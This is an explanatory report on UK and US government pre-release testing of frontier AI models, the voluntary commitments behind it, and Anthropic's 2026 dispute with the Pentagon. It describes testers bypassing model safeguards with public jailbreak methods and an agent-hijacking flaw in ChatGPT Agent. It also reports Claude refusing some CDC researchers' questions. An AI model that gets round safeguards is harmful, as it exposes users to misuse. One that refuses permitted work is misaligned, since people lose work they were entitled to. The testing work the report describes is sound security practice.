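# Whether AI developers return to government testing and security cooperation after disputes

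## How governments test AI models, and what counts as a developer's return

In pre-release testing, an outside body examines an AI model before its developer offers it to customers. In Britain and the United States, small government institutes do this for the most capable general-purpose models, which come from a handful of companies known as frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The two governments want to learn, while there is still time to act, whether a new model could help someone break into computer networks or build a biological or chemical weapon. They rely on the companies' consent to do this testing. In 2026, a contract dispute with the Pentagon, export controls, accidents during tests and a White House request to keep new models from British testers strained cooperation. Whether and how fully a developer resumes cooperation after such a break became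 a practical question for both governments.

### Two institutes that rely on consent

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The document says government must do part of this work because national security tests require very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department. The government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026) says the department's functions moved to other ministries. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition* reports that AISI went to the Cabinet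 Office, which coordinates government business around the prime minister.

The American counterpart is formally further from the centre of government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency inside the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Since autumn 2026 its name has been the one that heads its official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though its own news items still use CAISI. The description calls the centre industry's main point of contact in the federal government. Its staff sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of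 AISI's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

Neither institute can make a developer hand over a model. AISI lacks the legal power and relies on companies' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Only legislation would change that. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in November 2026, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. CAISI's legal position is, if anything, weaker. Congress had not given it permanent standing as of May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The White House has since continued to rely on consent, both in a testing framework that Wang (2026) describes in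 *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* and in a September pact with six technology companies. Duball calls the result a self-regulatory framework in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Consent can also fail for reasons outside the developer's control, as the White House request about British testers showed. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, conceded afterwards that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

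### One test from start to finish

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives the most detailed public description of the procedure. It dates from the institute's first year, so some details have probably changed.

A test starts with an agreement between the developer and the institute. In May 2026, for example, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. After agreeing in principle, the two sides still have to settle which version of each model the testers get, for how long, and what the company tells them about it. AISI also wants the company to guarantee that it will not log the testers' queries. Otherwise the developer could read the test questions and train a model on them, and that model would pass the next test without being any safer.

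Before a model arrives, AISI's staff write down the methods, the scoring rules and a draft of the report. Research directors and outside advisers review these documents. AISI calls this preregistration, a term from scientific research, and uses it because there is little time for quality control close to a launch date. Each company and each exercise has its own code name, and only people on a named list may see the material.

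Testers usually send queries to a model on the developer's servers and read its responses. Developers seldom hand over the model itself as a file. Some American tests take place in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

Testers' ability to switch off a model's safeguards matters as much as how they connect to it. Developers train commercial models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that scan questions and answers. When such a model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, the tester learns something about its safeguards but very little about whether it could give the instructions. AISI therefore asks for a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, and for the ability to turn off the filters and train the model further on AISI's own data. It also asks for the commercial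 version, to test whether the safeguards work. According to Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government*, CAISI's agreements of May 2026 also provide for models with reduced or disabled safeguards.

AISI then tests the model in tiers. The light tier uses automated tests that take a few days, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. If these tests show a worrying rise in ability, AISI moves to a standard tier, which involves more manual work and takes another one to two weeks, and then to an elevated tier, which can take several weeks.

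For cyber risk, testers often set "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. Success is easy to score, and testers can use increasingly difficult targets to see how far the model gets. For chemical and biological risk, testers cannot responsibly let someone attempt mass harm with the model's help, so they use substitutes. They ask the model open-ended questions and have a second model grade the answers against a rubric written by domain experts, after checking that its grades match those of human graders. Specialists also question the model at length. In the most expensive studies, one group attempts a harmless but related task with the model's help, and another attempts the same task with ordinary tools such as internet search. The difference between the groups' results, called the "uplift", measures how much the model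 helped. Each substitute has its own sources of error, and AISI warns against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone.

AISI reports its results privately to the developer before release, so that the company can fix the problems testers found. It later publishes selected results, leaving out proprietary and security-sensitive material, and keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation (summarised in techUK, 2024). It does not declare models safe, because it considers the science too immature to certify them. The public may also learn of a test from the system card, the report on capabilities and risks that a developer publishes with a model. System cards often list outside testers.

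### How much access is enough

Recent research suggests that testers get less access than this procedure needs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. Time is the easiest to compare. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, including AISI, had a week or less. By AISI's own timetable, a week is enough for the light tier's automated tests and perhaps a report on them. Charnock and colleagues worry most about false negatives, in which testers miss a dangerous ability, and a short testing period makes these more likely.

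They classify access to the model on a scale from black-box (the tester sees only questions and answers) through grey-box (some view of the model's internal workings, or the ability to train it further) to white-box (full access to the internals). A helpful-only model, which has its safeguards off, still counts as black-box. Removing the safeguards removes one obstacle, but the testers still have to find a hidden ability by asking the right question. AISI also requests further training on the testers' own data, which counts as grey-box access and gives a better estimate of the worst case.

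The two institutes get deeper access than most outside evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites their work with OpenAI and Anthropic as examples, and notes that access usually depends on the developer's discretion and rarely starts more than a few weeks before launch. But the institutes may no longer have the deepest access. In November 2026 OpenAI promised four private evaluators some of the resources its own researchers use, including intermediate versions of models, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This goes well beyond what AISI asked for in its first year, and suggests that companies limit testing time and access to their models partly by choice.

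### What a developer gains and risks

Developers can refuse government testing. The most tangible reason to agree is that testers find flaws before attackers do. According to the AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI and Anthropic gave it and CAISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards, and the joint work led to fixes for vulnerabilities. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that both companies published accounts of this work on 6 October 2025. A government tester can also bring classified knowledge about weapons and hostile groups that a company cannot easily obtain elsewhere.

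A good result from an independent body carries more weight with customers and legislators than the company's own assurance. Testing can also earn a company political goodwill, although the value of that is harder to measure. By August 2026 OpenAI was asking policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which suggests that it saw some benefit in testing.

Testing also has drawbacks for developers, including delay. Twenty working days is a long time when competitors release models every few weeks, and the developer may keep changing the model during that time, so that testers examine a different version from the one customers get. Someone at the company also has to supervise the work. Leaks are a less likely but more serious danger. Charnock and colleagues describe how a tester with grey-box access could work out details of a model's architecture, and how leaked notes on ways around its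 safeguards would help attackers. Testers who work with several companies might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

Test findings can also be used against the developer, since evidence of a dangerous ability gives officials a reason to restrict the model. According to reports in May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, prompted the US administration to consider mandatory review of new models. A company in conflict with the government may fear this use of its test results more than a leak.

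Charnock and colleagues think that remote access, confidentiality agreements, audit trails and a dedicated liaison officer can contain most of the security and staffing problems. They add that companies often volunteer for outside assessments, and infer that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks. This inference is weak because companies volunteer for the access they currently grant, which Charnock and colleagues themselves describe as limited, and that is little evidence of whether they would find deeper access worthwhile. Technical safeguards also do not address a developer's fear of what a government will do with an accurate finding.

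### Four relationships that news reports merge

Besides having its models tested by a civilian institute, a developer may cooperate with a government on security by exchanging information with public agencies about vulnerabilities, attacks and threats. In October 2026 the British government announced that AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the ministry responsible for digital policy would work together on containing incidents caused by AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A developer could take part in this kind of work and still decline every pre-release test.

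Selling models to government agencies is a commercial matter, governed by contracts and purchasing rules. Military use also raises the question of what the armed forces may do with a model once they have it. A developer may be willing to sell a defence ministry a model for office work but refuse to let the ministry use it to select targets.

A developer can have a testing agreement with the government while in dispute with it over military use and sales, as Anthropic's position in the spring of 2026 shows. In March the Pentagon named the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars a company's products from some or all defence contracts, after Anthropic refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. The president and the defence secretary also outlined a six-month phase-out of its tools across government, which extended the dispute to ordinary sales. Yet in May Tom's Hardware listed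 Anthropic among the developers with a renegotiated CAISI testing agreement.

The separation has limits. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, to support the evaluation of AI during procurement. CAISI's remit also includes coordinating with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. A developer in dispute with one of these bodies has some reason to ask who else will see its test results.

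### The four steps of a return

A return means that a developer resumes a form of cooperation that had stopped, whether the developer ended or refused it or someone else obstructed it. Announcements tend to come before the cooperation itself, so it helps to measure a return in steps.

| Step | What happens | What an outsider can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | The two sides discuss resuming | A statement by either side, or press reports |
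| Agreement | They accept terms for resuming | A signed text or a joint announcement |
| Access | Testers run the model before its release | Confirmation from the institute that names the model, and ideally the version and dates |
| Published results | The institute or the developer reports what the tests found | An institute report, or a system card that names the tester and gives its findings |

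Larkfield, an invented company, stops giving models to a government institute in January after a dispute over a leaked report. The two sides meet in April, and in June they sign a new agreement under which Larkfield will provide early access "where practicable". Newspapers report that the company is back. In September Larkfield releases its next model without giving the institute early access, explaining that the tight schedule made it impracticable. The institute's staff then open an account and test the model as any customer could, with the filters on and a cap on the number of queries. Larkfield has reached the second step, a signed agreement, but has gone no further. The September tests don't count as access because they came after release and because the filters hid what the model could do.

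Real pledges can be vaguer than Larkfield's. In November 2026, ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to permit some independent testing of their models, but it was unclear how the promise would be enforced, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Such a declaration may lead to an agreement with a particular institute, but it does not itself give testers access to a model.

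A developer can return to testing but give less access than before. For example, a company that once gave testers a helpful-only model for three weeks might now give them the commercial version for three days. If no results are published, the developer may have objected, or the institute may have decided not to publish, perhaps because the findings were classified. Only the developer's objection would count as a shortfall in its return.

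### Five grounds of credibility

Whether developers stop or resume cooperating matters to the institutes because outsiders cannot repeat most of their tests. Readers therefore have to judge the organization that produced a result by its access, skill, independence, openness and effect on decisions.

Access is the easiest to check if the institute or the developer publishes the terms. A useful report would give the model version, the state of its safeguards, the number of days of access and the information the company supplied. Without these details, a finding of "no serious risk" deserves little confidence, because the test may have been too shallow to find one.

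One sign of an institute's skill is that other specialists use its work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that independent evaluators and several other national institutes use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for testing in April 2026, and security experts widely cited the findings it released six days after Anthropic announced the model. Citations are imperfect evidence, because experts have little else to cite when almost nobody else has the model. A better check is to compare an institute's forecast of what a model can do with what users and attackers manage to do with it after release.

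An outsider can judge an institute's independence by asking who appoints its head, who funds it, and who can withhold its reports. CAISI would have more trouble than AISI showing that it is independent. Two former officials told the Associated Press that officials recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. CAISI is also supposed to protect American technology from "burdensome" foreign regulation, which is in tension with its task of finding faults in that technology. AISI has a motive to be lenient about a company's current model because it needs access to the next one, though it may not act on that motive.

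The Commerce Department said in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them of unreleased models. Where no report exists, outsiders have to take the department's word. CAISI did publish evaluations of Chinese models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, but by August members of Congress were asking why its public reports had stopped. Some secrecy is legitimate, because test questions lose their value once developers can train on them. That is a much less convincing reason to withhold the terms of access, the broad results, or the text and metrics of the August 2026 US testing framework, which the White House had not disclosed when it announced the framework.

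The last ground is effect on decisions, meaning whether anyone acts differently because of a test. In government, for example, Burnham cited his conversations with AISI when he warned late in 2026 about AI systems that improve themselves, and he asked the institute to publish the letter that had briefed him, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. For developers, the evidence would be a repaired safeguard or a postponed launch that the company itself attributes to the test. Repairs are on record from the 2025 work with OpenAI and Anthropic, but these are easier to secure because a company wants its vulnerabilities fixed. The harder case is when the institute considers a model too dangerous to release and the developer disagrees. Voluntary cooperation does not then guarantee any action, as the Commons committee observed.

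## 2023 to 2025: voluntary agreements and the first missed tests

Government testing of unreleased models is based on promises that companies made at two international summits, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024. British ministers described the Bletchley promises in stronger terms than the companies had agreed to, and many of the disputes over the next two years were about that difference.

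### What the companies promised

On the second day of the Bletchley summit, a smaller group of governments and companies held a session on testing. The chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), lists Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The governments and companies "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models, and acknowledged that tests for dangerous capabilities "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed".

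The statement makes governments responsible for arranging those tests for models "developed within their countries", in collaboration with other governments "as appropriate". It does not commit any company to giving a model to a particular institute before release. Most of the companies were American, so even the text gave Britain only a weak claim to test their models.

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, put it more strongly the same day. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said governments and companies had reached a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models "before they are released". He also welcomed the companies' willingness to deepen the access that Britain already had. Other official accounts were more cautious. A UK government press release stated only that governments had a role in seeing that external testing takes place. After the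 Seoul summit, a minister told Parliament that leaders and companies had agreed to "the principle that states have a role" in testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Seoul Summit*.

Six days later, Matt Clifford, who had represented Sunak in the summit negotiations, gave MPs the fullest explanation of the agreement, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He counted nine companies, treating Google and its DeepMind laboratory as one, and said they had agreed to tests for the most extreme risks before releasing their next models. Asked whether the agreement was binding, he said it was "not a law" and that in theory the companies could "walk away from it tomorrow", but he thought they had entered into it in good faith.

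Three leading laboratories had promised over the summer to give access, but Clifford also said that officials were still negotiating the formal agreements, which he called hugely complex because of commercial secrets, intellectual property and security. Britain wanted access in the form that the public would have, and was not asking for the models' weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. The institute later sought helpful-only access, which goes further than public access.

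The second set of promises came on 21 May 2024, when 16 organizations, including most of the Bletchley companies, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Others joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is more detailed than the Bletchley statement but hardly firmer on government testing. Companies undertake to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and as part of that assessment they should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". These could come from independent third parties, the companies' "home governments" or other bodies that those governments consider suitable.

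A definition at the end of the commitments says that a company's home government is the government of the country where it has its headquarters. For OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, this was the US government. AISI could still test their models as a third party, or as a body that the US government thought suitable, but the commitments gave it no standing of its own.

The signatories went somewhat further on openness. They promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations. They also promised to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks. A company could meet this promise by saying that no government had tested its model. The firmest commitment was that companies would not deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds, but each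 company set its own thresholds.

### The complaints of spring 2024

Friction appeared within three months of Bletchley. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that companies were urging AISI to speed up its tests, and that people close to the companies stressed they had no legal duty to change or delay a product because of the results. China Daily relayed the story and quoted AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, as replying that "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released". This was Sunak's version of the agreement, which the Bletchley chair's statement doesn't quite support. Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests* reported that the companies also wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if AISI found faults. The Bletchley text had answered neither of these reasonable questions.

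On 17 April Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons science committee, asked the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, whether AISI had received the models that developers were about to release and whether the companies had made any changes the institute requested. Donelan said the institute was testing models before and after deployment, but she could not name them because the information was "highly commercially sensitive". She said the government expected "relevant action" if testers found risks (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2024).

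Politico reported the same week that three of the four main developers had not given AISI access before release. The AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the report named the three as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Only Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had provided a model in time. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful language model available to the public, without giving AISI time to test it.

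The companies gave different explanations. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Better procedures might overcome Clark's practical objection, but a more efficient British institute would not have resolved Clegg's, which was about who had the right to ask. A month later, the Seoul signatories adopted a text that was largely consistent with Clegg's position.

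The Politico report relied largely on unnamed sources, and neither AISI nor a developer could easily rebut it without disclosing which unreleased models were being tested. The minister who reported to Parliament after the Seoul summit said that the institute had carried out its first pre-deployment tests. But the Claude 3 case does not depend on anonymous sources, because Clark was asked about it and gave a reason instead of denying it. For its article *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Computer Weekly asked the technology department about the missing access, and officials replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

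On 28 May 2024, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, which addressed the suggestion that AISI could not get access to unreleased models. "If true, this would undermine the delivery of the institute's mission", the committee wrote, as quoted by Computer Weekly. It asked the government to list the models AISI had tested before release and any changes that followed, and to name any developer that had refused. Parliament was already preparing to dissolve for the July election, so the ministers the committee was addressing soon left office.

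### Agreements with the American institute and two joint tests

Anthropic changed course within weeks. When it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it announced that AISI had tested the model before deployment and shared the results with its American counterpart, under a partnership the two governments had signed in April. The procedure Clark had called "very difficult" had become possible within one model generation. The criticism may have helped, though AISI had also had several more months to recruit staff and build its tests.

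On 29 August 2024 the US institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding that set out how the institute would get access to major new models before and after their release. The institute also planned to work closely with AISI to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The agreements were voluntary, like the Bletchley statement, but each was between one company and one institute and dealt with access to models. In September OpenAI said it had given both institutes early access to a research version of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering.

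The two institutes published their first joint test on 19 November 2024. It covered an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released four weeks earlier. The testers examined the model's abilities in biology, cyber operations, and software and AI development, and tried to defeat its safeguards. In one cyber test, the American team gave the model a public set of 40 capture-the-flag exercises. It solved 13 (32.5 per cent) and the best comparison model solved 14 (35 per cent), a difference too small to rank one above the other.

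Testers got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases, using methods that were already public. The institutes noted that other research had found similar weaknesses in other companies' systems. Anthropic received the findings before release and still released the model.

A second joint report followed on 18 December, about two weeks after OpenAI released the full version of o1. This one covered cyber operations, biology and software development, but had no separate section on safeguards. In the cyber tests, o1 solved 18 of the same 40 exercises (45 per cent), four more than the best comparison model. Part of the gain came from cryptography problems that no other tested model had solved. The institutes found o1 broadly comparable with models already on the market in biology and software development.

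Neither report gives the number of days the testers had. The institutes called their results preliminary and wrote only that they had limited time and resources, and that more of either could have changed the findings. The tests nevertheless went further than anything the Bletchley companies had promised. For the first time, outsiders could read what two governments had found in a model they tested before its release, including an unflattering result about its safeguards. But outsiders could not learn whether either institute had advised delaying the release.

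### Two new names

Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in the first half of 2025. Britain did so first, on 14 February, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the "S" in AISI would stand for "security". The institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and a new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

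That changed the institute's scope. At Bletchley it had shown delegates that a model gave less ambitious advice to users who seemed working class. A few days later, Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he regarded bias as a safety risk. By 2025 the government wanted the institute to look more like a branch of national security. The government kept the tests on cyber and biological risks that developers had already accepted.

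The narrower remit did not address a different complaint from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Its paper *Safety first?* argues that tests of a general-purpose model reveal little about the safety of a product built on it, because so much depends on where people use the product and how they behave around it. The institute also described voluntary testing as "without teeth".

The change in Washington was more openly political. On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer be limited by such standards. The centre was to help American companies and examine foreign AI systems for security threats.

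The voluntary American tests continued after Lutnick's announcement, though it could have ended the programme. Developers dealt with much the same testers on much the same subjects, but the sponsor's stated purpose had changed.

### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

In April 2024, Google was the only large developer reported to have given AISI a model in time. A year later, it was accused of breaking its commitments. On 25 March 2025, it made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, available to the public under the label "experimental". The model card, a short document on a model's abilities and tests, came out about three weeks later and contained little about safety testing. A fuller version at the end of April mentioned external testers but did not identify them.

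On 29 August 2025, Time reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter to Google DeepMind, organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They accused the company of violating the Seoul commitments and called the release a dangerous precedent. They asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, to set a timetable for publishing safety reports, and to name the government bodies and other third parties that had tested each model.

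Google told Time that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after releasing the model on 25 March. It denied any breach and said that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, went through rigorous checks, including by AISI and other outside testers.

Whether this was a breach depends on the promise. The Bletchley statement said tests should take place before deployment as well as after it, and AISI clearly got access too late for that, but the statement put the duty on governments. The Seoul text never obliged Google to let AISI test anything, so the parliamentarians had a stronger case on the promises of openness. People were using the model for weeks before they could read an account of its risks, and months passed before Google said when AISI had received the model. Calling the model experimental was a poor excuse, since the label doesn't limit what the public can do with it.

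Google gave earlier access to its next major model, Gemini 3. When it announced the model in November 2025, Google said it had provided early access to bodies including AISI and had obtained assessments from several private testing firms. By Google's account, then, AISI had the model before release. The announcement did not include AISI's findings or the dates of access, so it isn't possible to tell whether the testers had several weeks or a few days.

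### What OpenAI and Anthropic got out of it

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with CAISI and AISI. These accounts are the best public evidence from this period of what a developer gains by cooperating. (Whittaker, who described the same work for AISI, dates them to October, but the companies' posts are dated September.)

According to OpenAI, CAISI's testers discovered two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product released in July 2025 that can operate websites and other software for a user. An attacker could have combined the flaws with a known way of misleading AI agents to take control of a user's session. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day. OpenAI also says that AISI sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards meant to stop people from getting help with biological weapons, and that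 the company responded by making engineering fixes and retraining some of its filters.

Anthropic had the institutes attack early versions of the filters that protect its Claude models. Most of the weaknesses they found could be repaired one at a time, but one led Anthropic to redesign part of the safeguard system because a patch would have left the underlying fault. Anthropic concluded that testers do better with deep access over a long period than with a single examination before launch. Eighteen months earlier, a co-founder of the company had doubted that testing before launch could be done at all.

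Both companies wrote these accounts themselves, after fixing the flaws they chose to disclose. Neither reported a case in which an institute wanted a model held back. But the benefit they describe is believable, because companies routinely pay security firms for this kind of work and two governments were doing it for free.

### Reputation as the only sanction

British ministers had relied a good deal on the companies' concern for their reputations. Donelan explained the reasoning to MPs in December 2023, in a second session of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). She said that a law takes about a year to pass and the next models were due within six months, whereas voluntary agreements could start at once. When one member said some Harvard academics worried that the people running technology companies had little regard for democracy, she disagreed: "the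 proof is in the pudding: they voluntarily signed up".

But signing had required very little of the companies. Greg Clark suggested to her that large firms might welcome government involvement because rules can keep smaller rivals out. Clifford had already given a better reason for doubt. He said OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 before release, when it had no serious competitor. He expected commercial pressure to make that much harder with the next version, because testing delays sales. A company's reputation would have to outweigh this pressure at each launch.

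Reputation can also discipline a company only if others find out what it has done. In April 2024 Donelan refused to say which models AISI was testing, so Parliament could not know who had cooperated. In both of the best-known cases, journalists exposed what the companies had done, but only after the models were on sale. Commercial confidentiality can justify silence about a model before its launch, but it is hard to see why it should stop a government from saying afterwards whether its testers had seen the model.

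Public criticism probably had some effect. Anthropic gave AISI its next major model two months after the Politico report, and Google gave early access to Gemini 3 less than three months after the parliamentarians' letter. The timing is consistent with companies disliking being named, but also with other explanations, such as better-prepared testers, signed agreements and the practical help that OpenAI and Anthropic later described. Even if criticism did help, it only secured access to the next model and changed nothing for the one already released.

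Reputation also worked unevenly. Google's record got worse between 2024 and 2025, although it had been praised for its early cooperation. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI all attended the Bletchley summit but did not sign their testing agreements with CAISI until May 2026, two and a half years later. If reputation alone had been enough, they should have signed sooner.

The British government seemed at times to accept that voluntary agreements were not enough. In July 2025, when asked about compulsory testing before release, a minister said the government would bring forward AI legislation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). No bill had appeared by October, when Kanishka Narayan was asked a similar question. He said that AISI tested models before and after deployment "in voluntary collaboration" with developers and had examined more than 30 since 2023 (Parallel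 Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). That total covers both kinds of test, so it doesn't show how many of the models AISI received before deployment.

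## February to November 2026: Anthropic's break with the Pentagon

The dispute that broke out in February 2026 was about a sales contract and what the US armed forces could do with a model after buying it, whereas the disputes of 2023 to 2025 were about testing itself. Neither CAISI nor AISI was a party to it, but it put Anthropic, one of the companies they depended on, into open conflict with the US government, and either side could have made testing part of the dispute.

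### Two exceptions to "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, and for more than a year both sides seemed content. The fullest account of the break is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out facts that the parties mostly did not dispute. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

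By then the department was using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers with looser rules than the commercial one. Its rules allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that select and attack targets without human control.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

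Anthropic had a different reason for each exception. It objected to autonomous weapons mainly because Claude was not yet reliable enough, and a mistake could kill people. A better model might one day remove that objection, but not the objection to surveillance, which was about the law. The company argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would offer little protection. This is why the Pentagon's offer to respect the law did not settle the dispute.

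From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The exchanges were polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Both sides were blunter in public. Amodei published a long essay in January that called for firm limits on how democracies use AI, and Hegseth said his department would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars".

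### The order of 27 February and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because together they treat the company as both dangerous and indispensable.

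On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even on work unrelated to defence. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute gave him the power to order this.

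Civilian agencies complied within days. The General Services Administration (GSA) suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service, and the Treasury ended all use of Anthropic's products. Several offices of the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, removed the products in early March. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

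The formal designation, dated 3 March, relied on two laws. One, Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, dates from 2010 and lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

Contract talks continued while officials prepared these documents. On 2 March Michael signed the memorandum justifying the designation, in which he called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The same day, Anthropic received notice of its designation, and a news site published an internal memo in which Amodei had accused the Pentagon and OpenAI of lying about their own new agreement. The emails submitted to the court end on that date, without a contract. The leaked memo may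 have ended the talks, but the only evidence for that is the timing. On 9 March Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts.

### The Pentagon's case

Commanders need to know that the software they plan an operation around will work, and Claude refuses some requests. The Pentagon could cite a case from 2025, when Claude declined to answer some questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The department feared that a similar refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

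Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of its limits. Later, he said, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. He took both incidents as signs that the company wanted a say in operations. The Pentagon also saw this as a matter of principle, because the president and his appointees, unlike a software supplier, answer to voters for military decisions.

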